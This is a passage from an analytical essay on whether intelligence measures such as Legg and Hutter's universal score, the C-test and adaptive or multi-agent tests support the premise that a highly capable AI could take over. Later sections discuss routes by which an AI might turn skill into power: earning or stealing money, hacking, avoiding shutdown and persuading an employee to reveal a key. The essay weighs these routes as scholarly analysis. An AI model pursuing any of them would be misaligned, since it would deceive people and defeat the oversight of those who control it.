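Each environment consisted of three to nine cells with one-way connections between them. Two objects called Good and Evil moved from cell to cell, both repeating the same fixed sequence of moves from different starting points. An agent earned a positive reward when it shared a cell with Good and a negative one when it shared a cell with Evil. People saw coloured squares and abstract symbols on a screen. They learned from the instructions which symbol was theirs and that they should collect positive rewards, but not what the other symbols meant.

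The 20 participants were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each completed seven exercises, one for each number of cells, with 20 steps in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest. Q-learning did the same exercises. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259.

The difference between Q-learning and people was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning to a lead of about 0.05 for people. The sample was small but large enough to rule out a big human advantage in these environments.

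Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they did not conclude that it is as intelligent as a person. They suspected that the test was not general enough, though there are several other possible explanations for the result.

People may have spent much of the test working out what it was about. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on the same experiment, describes a questionnaire in which most participants said they did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through. Many also found the colours of the cells distracting. The thesis also describes a hand-written agent that steps into Good's cell whenever it can, which scored close to 0.5 in an eight-cell environment. Its run was much longer, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that neither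 the people nor Q-learning had mastered the task in the time available.

The environments also suited the program. Q-learning's table needs a row for each arrangement of Good, Evil and the agent. Because Good and Evil cannot share a cell, there are only 18 arrangements in the smallest environment and 648 in the largest, and a repeating pattern keeps returning to the same ones. Legg and Veness suspected that simple random patterns of this kind suit algorithms better than people. The experimenters had also tuned the program's two main settings by running each of 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. The tuning took four billion steps, while each person had 350 steps in total and no practice.

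Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later added, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012), that the exercises were independent of one another. This gave people little opportunity to apply what they learned in one task to the next, which they are supposed to do better than simple algorithms.

In the thesis, Insa Cabrera believed that people did not excel partly because environments were chosen by simplicity. In their 2012 paper, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues share the objection that simple environments dominate such a score. They doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on all problems.

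This criticism of Υ is fair, but it explains little of this result. The seven exercises counted about equally, and people and Q-learning did about equally well in each, so no reweighting could have put people clearly ahead. Simplicity affected the test only through the patterns for Good and Evil, since short patterns were more likely than long ones. Complexity did seem to hurt Q-learning more than people. The correlation between an environment's estimated complexity and the reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. People might therefore outperform Q-learning in more complex environments, although the participants already found the hardest patterns very difficult to follow.

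The choice of environments seems to explain this result better than the weights do, since none of the environments required language, knowledge of other people or experience with physical objects. Legg and Veness objected that the test differs greatly from Υ because it uses a small family of environments instead of sampling from all programs. The test is therefore only weak evidence about people's Υ. But if people scored no higher than Q-learning on a faithful estimate of Υ, the takeover premise would be doubtful, because Q-learning is not a threat to anyone.

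### Environments that contain other agents

Good and Evil followed a fixed sequence of moves whatever the person or program being tested did, so the exercises involved no social interaction. The original design called for randomly generated programs to control Good and Evil, with simpler programs more likely. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* that agents generated this way are so unsophisticated that social behaviour was very hard to find among them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) call it "virtually impossible" to generate an environment with social behaviour at random in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*.

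Simplicity weighting explains why. To behave socially, an agent has to notice what others do, remember it and adjust its own actions. If the code for this takes 100 bits, only about one random program in 10^30 will contain it. Environments with social behaviour count towards Υ, but a tester who samples at random will almost never see one.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues therefore put ready-made agents into the environments by hand. They used three learning programs (Q-learning and its relatives SARSA and QV-learning), an agent that moved at random, one that followed Good, and an "oracle" with access to Good's next move. Each scenario used 100 environments of nine cells, and agents that shared a cell split its reward.

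The learning programs did badly in company. The arrangements in the table below are a simple count of the ways to place Good, Evil and the other agents in nine cells, which is roughly the number of situations a learning program might have to store:

| Agents in the environment | Possible arrangements | Steps | Q-learning's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 648 | 10,000 | Approaching 0.5 |
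| Three learning programs | 52,488 | 100,000 | Close to 0.2 |
| Three learning programs and the random agent | 472,392 | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| All six agents | About 38 million | 10,000 | No better than random play |

The three learning programs did better than their individual scores suggest, because they had to share the rewards. Q-learning and SARSA each earned close to 0.2 and QV-learning around 0.1, so together they collected about as much as one program could alone. But competition cannot explain why the learning programs' scores collapsed when all six agents were present, because the agent that simply followed Good still did fairly well. They failed because they treated every new arrangement as a new situation, and 10,000 steps are far too few to learn about 38 million situations.

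The programs still did poorly when they cooperated. When all six agents pooled their rewards, each program received the average, so its reward was a weaker indication of whether its own action had helped. In another scenario, two Q-learning agents played as a team against two SARSA agents. On each team, one agent typically earned around 0.13 and its partner almost nothing.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed testing people in one of these environments too, and guessed that they would cope where the learning programs' performance had collapsed. Such a result would finally separate people from Q-learning, but it would not necessarily measure social skill. An agent that wanders at random has no beliefs or desires that anyone could influence, and the best way to deal with it is to ignore it. Someone could beat all three learning programs just by being good at ignoring distractions.

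A tester would already need some way of measuring agents' social intelligence to choose ones that would make a real test of persuasion. Hernández-Orallo and others had proposed avoiding this circularity with a kind of evolution that starts with simple random agents and repeatedly replaces those that earn little reward, so that each generation interacts with more capable agents than the last. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say the full process appears intractable and suggest approximating it with existing AI programs.

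### Sequence problems of known difficulty

The C-test, the letter-sequence test that Legg and Hutter discuss, uses complexity to set how hard each problem is, rather than to give hard problems less weight. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998. A computer searches for programs that generate a sequence, then rates the sequence by the smallest total of a program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. This total, known as Levin's Kt, balances length and speed in the same way as the simpler speed prior.

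One sequence with a rating of 12 begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The letters in odd positions (a, z, y, x) run backwards through the alphabet, and those in even positions (a, c, e) skip every second letter, so the next letter is g. Since each question must have one clearly simplest answer, the test excludes sequences like a, b, b, c, c. The next letter there could be c, if the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, or d, if every letter after a appears twice.

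Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report that people's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But in 2003 other researchers showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo's group took this to mean that the C-test had the same weakness. People who are good at continuing sequences tend to be good at many other things too, but a program written to continue sequences may be unable to do anything else. The same score can therefore be good evidence of wider ability in a person but almost no evidence of it in a machine.

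Legg and Veness raised two other problems with the C-test. It cannot measure exploration, because a sequence does not respond to the person continuing it. Finding the complexity of a sequence also takes an enormous search. For a program of 15 symbols, the test's designers had to run more than two trillion programs.

In *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026), Hernández-Orallo rebuilt the C-test for language models. A small language model replaces the minimal computer, and the "programs" are instructions in ordinary English, so the sequences can draw on human knowledge. For example, the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N gives the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements. The model being tested must give the next five terms, which here are M, A, S, P, S.

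The difficulty of a sequence depends on how much help the small model needs to continue it. Hernández-Orallo's system looks for the working hint that adds the least difficulty, such as "chemical elements". The less probable the small model rates the hint's words after seeing the sequence, the more difficulty the hint adds. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. The system then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes on the way to the answer. With 1,024 tokens, this adds another 10 bits and makes the difficulty 20. If the model needs no hint, only the logarithm counts.

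A weak model can help write questions that much stronger models fail. The system generates each sequence from a rule, so it already has the answer. The small model only has to follow a hint, while the models being tested have to discover the rule.

Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote 151 candidate questions. Of these, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 of those had no rival explanation of similar cost, and the small model Qwen3-14B could solve 51 with a hint. Twelve language models then attempted each question three times. They ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-2-7B, both small open models, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Hernández-Orallo fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate how its success rate fell as difficulty rose:

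| Model | Success falls to two-thirds at | Success falls to one-third at |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 bits | 182 bits |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 bits | 165 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 bits | 10 bits |

The hardest question had a difficulty of 380 bits, so the test can still measure stronger models, though it has few questions near that difficulty. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. Leaving out running time barely changed it, to −0.78, so on these questions the hint's contribution to difficulty accounted for nearly all of the correlation.

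The number of bits depends on the small model, just as Υ depends on the reference machine. GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell to one-third at 190 bits with Qwen3-14B as the small model, at 178 with Phi-4, and at 283 with the weaker Qwen3-8B. The last figure is beyond the hardest question that Qwen3-8B could certify. Hernández-Orallo also notes that the questions are all in English and lean towards Western culture, and that the test contains only sequences. He suggests small games as a possible next step.

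He also compared the models' results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines their scores on many other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.76 for the ten models in both. With so few models, the standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.94. This is still better evidence of a link with wider ability than the AIQ studies offer, because it compares the score with results from outside the test.

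However, simplicity weighting explains little of the new test's correlation with other abilities. The test measures how difficult a problem a model can solve, on a scale that incorporates human knowledge, so a high result is not evidence that simplicity-weighted averages track practical ability. The correlation also comes from language models that all learned from large amounts of human text, which probably gave them both their skill at sequences and their other abilities. It could easily break down for a system that got its score in another way, just as the link between sequence problems and general ability broke down when a simple program took the test instead of a person.

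## Can the weighting be changed so that the score reflects real-world ability?

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. In the earlier toy case, agent A did slightly better than agent B in two simple environments, only B succeeded in a 20-bit one, and A ranked higher. Suppose we give the 20-bit environment half of the total weight and divide the other half between the simple environments in their old proportion of four to one:

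| Environment | New weight | A's value | B's value | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 5 bits | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 20 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.45 | 0.90 |

B now scores twice as high as A, although neither agent has changed. B scores higher than A whenever the 20-bit environment has more than 1/11 of the weight, but simplicity weighting gave that environment about six millionths.

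The arithmetic is easy, but it gives no reason to choose a weight of one half rather than six millionths. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose weights that would make the score more relevant to our world.

### Measuring complexity against background knowledge

In a short survey, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, suggest that a tester who wants the score to reflect world knowledge can measure complexity relative to some background data, D, such as Wikipedia. The score becomes

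Υ_D(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ|D)) V(π, μ)

where K(μ|D) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment μ when the program can read D for free.

Suppose an environment where the agent must bargain in English takes 102,000 bits to specify, including 100,000 for the vocabulary. A program could extract the vocabulary from Wikipedia, so K(μ|D) might be only a little over 2,000 bits. The environment's weight then rises from about 10^(−30,705) to about 10^(−602). The combined weight of all environments with English speakers could rise even more. The length of the vocabulary limited this combined weight to about 2^(−100,000), but if a 100-bit program could extract the vocabulary from D, the limit would be about 2^(−100).

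These gains are enormous, but they barely change the weight of simple environments. A program can always ignore D, so an environment that took 10 bits without D takes at most a few more with it, and the playground slide still far outweighs any environment that uses English. Background data only makes some environments shorter to describe, whereas conditioning on a history of life on Earth would remove every environment that conflicts with it. Wikipedia describes people but doesn't contain a program that behaves like one, so simulating a person convincingly might still take a very long program.

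The tester also has to choose D. Legg and Hutter present the original measure as free of human bias, but a score based on Wikipedia isn't, because people wrote Wikipedia about the things that interested them.

### A reference machine that resembles reality

Measuring complexity relative to D is the same as measuring it on a computer that has D in its permanent memory, so it is one way of changing the reference machine. Legg and Veness discuss others. A machine that resembles Lisp, a list-based programming language, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one that resembles Prolog, a logic-based language, would give more weight to environments with logical rules. A moderately complex machine might have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. If the machine closely resembled the real world, each challenge's weight would reflect how likely an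 agent was to meet it in reality.

The weighting can be changed without changing the formula for Υ, by measuring K on a different reference machine. Legg and Veness think that if the machine is to be complex, the best choice is one that closely resembles reality. But such machines are far harder to develop, so they used BF for their own test.

Hibbard's more modest proposal is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language and represent actions and observations as numbers. Short programs that mix arithmetic with if-then rules usually respond similarly to similar actions. An agent can then predict what will happen from similar earlier situations, which is how people learn to predict the physical world.

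Neither proposal guarantees that the environments contain other agents. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues point out that Mars has three-dimensional space and physics but no other agents. They think that using simplicity weights to evaluate intelligence might be like evaluating it for Mars. Even a perfect simulation of Earth would give little weight to the rare situations on which a takeover might depend.

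### An exam that gets harder as the agent succeeds

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight in Υ. This figure fits a machine with one environment at each length, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 is about 94%. It doesn't hold for Υ in general, because other machines spread their weight much more widely. But a tester who picks environments at random will still draw the simplest ones repeatedly.

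Their alternative is an adaptive test, which works as follows:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time allowed to one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment at the current level. If there are none left, raise the level by 1.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, r, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply the level by 1 + r/2 and the time by 1.5, then go back to step 2.
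5. Whenever the test stops, the score is the average of all the values of r.

The level is the program's length plus the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time. Unlike plain Kolmogorov complexity, this sum is computable, and it excludes environments that take years to respond.

Complex environments count for much more in this test than in Υ. An agent that earned a steady 0.12 in each of 50 environments would end at a level of about 18, and one that earned a steady 0.30 would end at about 1,100. The agent that succeeds at the higher levels therefore scores more than twice as high, whereas in Υ a single environment of 1,100 bits can't affect the first 330 decimal places. An agent that can handle only simple environments will start well, but after it reaches its limit it will earn about zero in each new environment, and its average will keep falling.

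Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restrict which environments qualify. An agent that acts at random must average zero reward, and no agent may ever reach a point where its actions stop affecting its rewards. The second rule excludes environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does. It also excludes dead ends, such as being switched off. An AI that tried to take control and failed might well be switched off, so the test leaves out one of the main risks such an AI would have to manage.

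Speed affects the score too. Someone who needs a second for each action would earn nothing in the first 35 environments, because each lasts less than a second. Even if they got perfect results in the next 12, their average over all 47 would be only about 0.26, about six minutes into the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time, for testers who want to ignore speed.

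A higher level does not always mean a harder task. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imagine an environment that is complicated only after one particular sequence of actions. If the sequence is 30 choices between two actions, an agent choosing at random has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. Almost every agent would therefore see a simple environment, even though its program is long. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by rating a task by how much computation it takes to find an acceptable way of doing it and to check that it works. The tester has to decide what counts as acceptable.

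The experiment in which people did no better than Q-learning used a prototype based on this work. But it gave everyone the same seven exercises, so it provides little evidence of how well the adaptive procedure would distinguish people from simple programs.

### Environments full of evolving agents

Even a very hard environment might contain no other agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore turned the evolutionary process mentioned earlier, which repeatedly replaces agents that earn little reward, into a formula. They call it the Darwin–Wallace distribution, after the two biologists who proposed evolution by natural selection. It gives an environment μ that contains agents π₁ to π_m the probability

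p_i(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = 2^(−K(μ)) × q_i(π₁) × … × q_i(π_m)

where q_i(π) is how common agent π has become after i rounds of selection. Before the first round, an agent's probability depends only on its simplicity, so q₀(π) is 2^(−K(π)). In each round, an agent with average reward R, between −1 and 1, dies with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small numbers. New agents replace the dead. From time to time a new environment also replaces the old one, so that agents are rewarded for coping with each other and not for adapting to one place. The tested agent's score is then its average success in environments drawn with these probabilities.

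The effect depends heavily on where the replacements come from. Suppose δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, so an agent has a 6% chance of dying in each round if it earns nothing and a 1% chance if it earns the full reward. Suppose also that a socially skilled agent starts with a probability of 10^(−30) and always earns the full reward, while nearly all the others earn nothing. If replacements come from the starting distribution, one of the options Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow, the skilled agent will never be more than six times as common as it was at the start. If they come from the previous round's population, as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues specify, its share will grow by 5% a round, and it will be common after about 1,400 rounds.

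This works on paper because the definition uses probabilities. In a real simulation, a tester would have to generate around 10^30 agents before one like this was likely to appear. The odds are better in natural evolution because existing organisms improve a little at a time. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deliberately leave out mutation and inheritance, so every skilled agent has to come fully formed from a random draw. They also acknowledge that the distribution is uncomputable.

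There is some evidence that social environments deserve more weight. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite research showing that chimpanzees and human children deal with the physical world about equally well, for example in judging space, quantities and causes, but that the children are better at dealing with others. The takeover argument relies on comparing people with other apes, so a test without other agents could miss much of what sets people apart.

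But the new distribution also requires a tester to choose reference machines for both the environments and the agents, the number of agents, the number of rounds, and the rules for death and replacement. The surviving agents may also have little in common with people. They would share no human language and might have nothing like human loyalties or fears. Success among them would be evidence of general social skill, but only weak evidence that an AI could persuade a human official.

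### Choosing the tasks directly

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, which makes the choice of weights explicit. It treats goals and environments separately, and the user supplies a probability distribution over both. In simplified form, the score is

Σ w(μ, g) V(π, μ, g)

where w(μ, g) is the probability that the agent will have to pursue goal g in environment μ. If these probabilities accurately describe an AI's working life on Earth, the score is the AI's expected success on Earth. All the difficulty then lies in finding the right probabilities.

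In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) relate Goertzel's idea to restricting Υ to a domain of interest, such as tasks at which people excel. They choose games as the domain and give more weight to those with short descriptions and short running times. Each agent gets a practice period in which its rewards don't count, and it decides when to start the real test. They reject measures that adjust an agent's reward for the resources it uses, as a variant of Goertzel's does, because a program that acts randomly but very fast could score well. For example, if the measure divides reward by computing time, a program that earns 0.01 in a thousandth of a second scores higher than one that earns 0.9 in a full second.

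Games are easy to run and many people care about them, but skill at games may not carry over to anything else. Schaul and colleagues themselves recall that researchers expected progress in chess to produce techniques for solving real-world problems, and that it didn't.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues suggest a broader restriction, to tasks of "current and future human interest", for anyone who thinks the set of all computable tasks includes too much. A hard limit would add up 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) over those tasks alone. A soft limit would keep every task but multiply each term by the probability that people will care about that task. They warn that a hard limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. AIXI plans for every computable environment, so an agent that considered only tasks of human interest could do better on those tasks.

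A hard limit would also keep the simplicity weights on the remaining tasks. If noughts and crosses took 200 bits to describe and chess took 1,000, noughts and crosses would count 2^800 times as much as chess. Running a company would hardly count. A measure of real-world ability therefore needs new weights as well as a shorter list of tasks.

Genewein and colleagues don't apply the Legg–Hutter score literally when they discuss actual AI systems. They define artificial general intelligence as roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Both standards concern performance on tasks that people care about, and can be applied without knowing K.

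A list of tasks that interest people would include many that matter in a takeover, such as persuasion and business strategy. But it might omit avoiding shutdown, since few people want an AI to be good at that. To support the takeover premise, the weights would have to reflect how much each task helps an AI gain control, whether or not people want the task done.

### No reference machine is neutral

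The original Υ also depends on human judgement, because someone has to choose the reference machine, and that choice can determine which agents score highly. This weakens the case for rejecting all these proposals on the grounds that the original Υ involves no human judgement about which tasks matter.

Hibbard proved this by construction. For any environment, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and runs ordinary programs only after a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and with 20 or more zeros, all the others together have a weight of less than a millionth. An agent's score is therefore almost exactly half its value in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue will outscore nearly every other agent.

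Leike and Hutter extend the problem to AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible. For any version of AIXI, there is an environment where its first action leads to "hell", with no reward forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with full reward forever. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, as does any agent that always starts with the same action, while any agent that always starts with a different one scores at least 0.999.

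The two machines can be fairly similar. Multiplying every old weight by 0.001 is the same as adding about 10 bits to each program's length. Ten bits would be a small overhead for translating between two programming languages, but here it moves AIXI from the top of the scale almost to the bottom.

Leike and Hutter also prove that the agent can have the bad machine when the test uses a normal one. Whatever reference machine the test uses, there is a version of AIXI, built on some other machine, that scores almost as low as any agent can. This AIXI acts optimally given its own starting beliefs, but those beliefs lead it to follow a terrible policy.

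Bad agents can also score highly. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, we can choose a reference machine that brings the policy's score as close as we like to the highest score possible on that machine. Even an agent that does nothing can score close to 1 if nearly all the weight goes to an environment that gives rewards until the agent acts and never afterwards.

If rewards after some fixed cycle do not count, there is a machine on which all agents tie. When agents have two possible actions, every program on this machine begins with a list of bits, one for each cycle that counts. Whenever the bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All lists have equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward.

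### Do natural machines avoid the problem?

The usual reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can cause serious problems in the worst case, but they expect a fairly natural one to allow a useful test of today's learning programs. They add that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score well on any machine if they can first train on sample environments. In the heaven-and-hell case, a few samples would show AIXI which first action to avoid.

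This answers the most extreme examples well, but "natural" still needs a definition. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who gave each machine a probability based on how short a program other machines need to simulate it. This works only if the probabilities converge, and Müller proved that they never do. Another idea is to allow only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. As Leike and Hutter point out, the tester then has to choose the standard machine.

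Hibbard's solution is to restrict the environments so that none can dominate the score. His finite measure gives equal weight to machines with the same number of states and sets a minimum number of states. With ten states and two possible actions, observations and rewards, there are about 10^32 machines, so none can have more than about 10^(−32) of the weight. Machines with more states can have more total weight than those with fewer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it is unclear how to choose the minimum, and that a test without simple environments cannot measure agents of low intelligence.

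The experiments with BF give the reply some support, because the agents mostly ranked as expected. But in Vadinský's runs, changing the number of symbols changed the ranking, even though this is a small adjustment to one machine. No one has shown that rankings stay the same across many natural machines.

Even if natural reference machines agreed, the takeover premise would gain little. Their agreement would show that they all measure much the same ability, but not that this ability is useful on Earth. BF is about as natural as a reference machine can be, and its short programs contain no people, property or governments. Hibbard concludes that a measure's usefulness depends mainly on how its weights abstract from our world. This is the opposite of Legg and Hutter's original aim of favouring no particular world.

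### The price of relevance

A measure is a poor guide to success in our world unless it reflects what that world is like, and making it do so requires someone to judge which tasks matter. Relying on that judgement is a real drawback in a definition meant to cover any possible agent, but much less of a problem in an argument about AI on Earth. Evidence can support the judgement, as when an examiner uses accident records to justify testing pilots on engine failures.

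Evidence about how companies, armies and computer networks work could justify giving weight to negotiation or hacking, but an exact figure, such as one half for a 20-bit environment, would be much harder to defend. Where the evidence leaves a range of reasonable weights, the tester can check whether the ranking stays the same across that range. B beats A whenever the complex environment gets more than 1/11 of the weight, so people who would give it a quarter can still agree with people who would give it three-quarters that B is better.

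Weighting environments by their relevance to the real world makes it easier to defend the premise that a high score implies the power to take over, but harder to show that AI will become far more intelligent than people. If all the weight goes to a single environment, our world, with control over people as the goal, an AI with a high enough score could take control by definition. But anyone who claims that AI will reach such a score is then assuming what the argument was supposed to prove, that AI will be able to take over. Less extreme weights avoid this circularity by rewarding separate abilities, such as planning, persuasion and research, that testers can measure before any takeover. The argument then requires evidence that AI systems are acquiring those abilities, and progress on a simplicity-weighted score cannot provide it.

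## Would an agent that excelled at real-world tasks thereby gain power?

An AI might plan, persuade, hack and do research better than any person and still control nothing. Human experts are often in this position. In *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton points out that scientists often find workable solutions to the world's problems but cannot carry them out, because only people at the top of government have that power. The takeover premise assumes that a skilled enough AI would overcome this obstacle.

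### How skill could turn into power

Bostrom argues that an AI could use one superhuman skill to gain others. If it were very good at earning money, for example, it could buy computing power and hire people to do whatever it couldn't do itself.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that the skills on Bostrom's list would put an AI in charge. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who seldom run companies or countries. They also expect little from social manipulation, since greater intelligence doesn't help much in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. They expect an AI's self-improvement to hit hard limits if progress comes mainly from more hardware. The AI would then need resources before it could become much more intelligent, whereas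 Bostrom's argument depends on the AI using its intelligence to get them.

The point about engineers is weaker for an AI than for a person. An engineer's employer owns the results of the work, but an AI that broke into a bank might keep the money. The comparison with dogs is weak too, since people domesticated them. The point about hardware has more support. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, with better hardware contributing a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and more efficient algorithms 3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of this growth. An AI that could only rewrite its own software would therefore still make progress, but it would lack the sources of more than half of this growth.

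David Chalmers stated the link between capacities more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The argument requires some capacity, such as skill at designing AI, that helps a system build further systems with even more of it, but this doesn't have to be a single quantity called intelligence. The capacity must also correlate with others that matter to us, so that they grow along with it. Chalmers regarded the strength of this correlation as an open question, but suggested that a system without some ability might still be able to build another system that had it. This is a plausible way for an AI to gain skills, but it doesn't explain how an AI would gain power, since even a skilled negotiator needs something to negotiate with.

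In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue, like Bostrom, from humanity's rise over other species. People can predict and steer events even in areas that evolution never prepared them for, such as spaceflight. Our ancestors began with no money, tools or allies, so their intelligence seems to have produced power almost from nothing.

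Barak and Edelman instead think our ability to pass on knowledge may matter more than the difference in intelligence between one person and one chimpanzee. By their account, the scientific revolution enlarged the economy about 10,000-fold, though people's brains were no better than those of hunter-gatherers. They add that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not because he was cleverer.

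This argument is a good reply to anyone who credits individual brainpower alone, but it may make machines look more dangerous. A person needs years of teaching to become a doctor, whereas a copy of an AI has everything the original learned. Genewein and colleagues list this kind of copying among the advantages of digital intelligence. AI systems can also share the raw records of their experience, and systems with the same design can directly pool what they learn from it. If people dominate other species because they accumulate knowledge, machines could do the same much faster, and they would start with the written record of human civilisation.

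### Copies, speed and the outside world

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, which could work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

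A country like this would be far more capable than any individual, but its copies would need computers that somebody owns. If a million copies each did work worth €60,000 a year, they could earn €60 billion a year, provided customers wanted that much more of the work at the same price. The money would go to the owner unless the AI had some way to keep it. The copies might also share blind spots, so they could all make the same mistake at once.

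Amodei does not expect even this many geniuses to transform the world overnight. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns: an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence is of little use when something else is in short supply. The writer Kelly (2017) had made the general point that intelligence is only one factor in progress, and Amodei lists five things that limit it:

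- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster because the biologist is clever, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits, for example on the energy that a computation needs.

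The table shows how much the first limit matters. It gives the overall speed-up of a project that alternates between thinking and waiting for the outside world, when an AI speeds up only the thinking.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

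If thinking takes up half the time in a project and the rest can't be sped up, an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person would finish only about twice as fast. The advantage is much larger in work that consists almost entirely of thought, such as searching for flaws in software. An AI could therefore be far ahead of people in hacking but only slightly ahead in building factories.

Amodei also gives reasons to think that the limits are less restrictive than they seem. Many of the major discoveries in biology come from a small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times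 as often. Over time, intelligence can also be used to get round a limit, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones in a dish. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, doubting that anyone can be confident that a bottleneck will remain after many times more intellectual work than our civilisation has ever put into any topic.

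The limits also assume that the AI behaves well. Amodei says that an aligned AI, one with the aims its makers intended, would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. An AI attempting a takeover might ignore those constraints. It would not have to wait for a regulator's permission, although it would have to deal with the police. Amodei evidently doesn't regard the list as a guarantee of safety, because in a later essay about AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses the same definition of powerful AI for the level that raises concerns for civilisation.

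### Neither omniscient nor omnipotent

Genewein and colleagues state that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list six kinds of fundamental limit. The right-hand column below adds an example of how each limit might affect a takeover.

| Limit | What it restricts | Possible effect on a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, and the energy and space that computation needs | Small: light could travel halfway round the Earth in a fifteenth of a second |
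| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | A new weapon would still need testing |
| Physical manipulation | Which objects are possible, and how fast and cheaply anyone can build them | Robots and power stations would take time to build |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control with incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements | The AI might not know who was watching it |
| Complexity theory | Problems that need too much computation | Trying every 128-bit key would take too long |
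| Logic | Questions that no program can settle | Small: few practical plans depend on them |

Genewein and colleagues caution that these limits don't tell us whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing. The limits from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions may work well in practice. An AI could avoid some of the limits, for example by persuading an employee to reveal a key that it could never guess.

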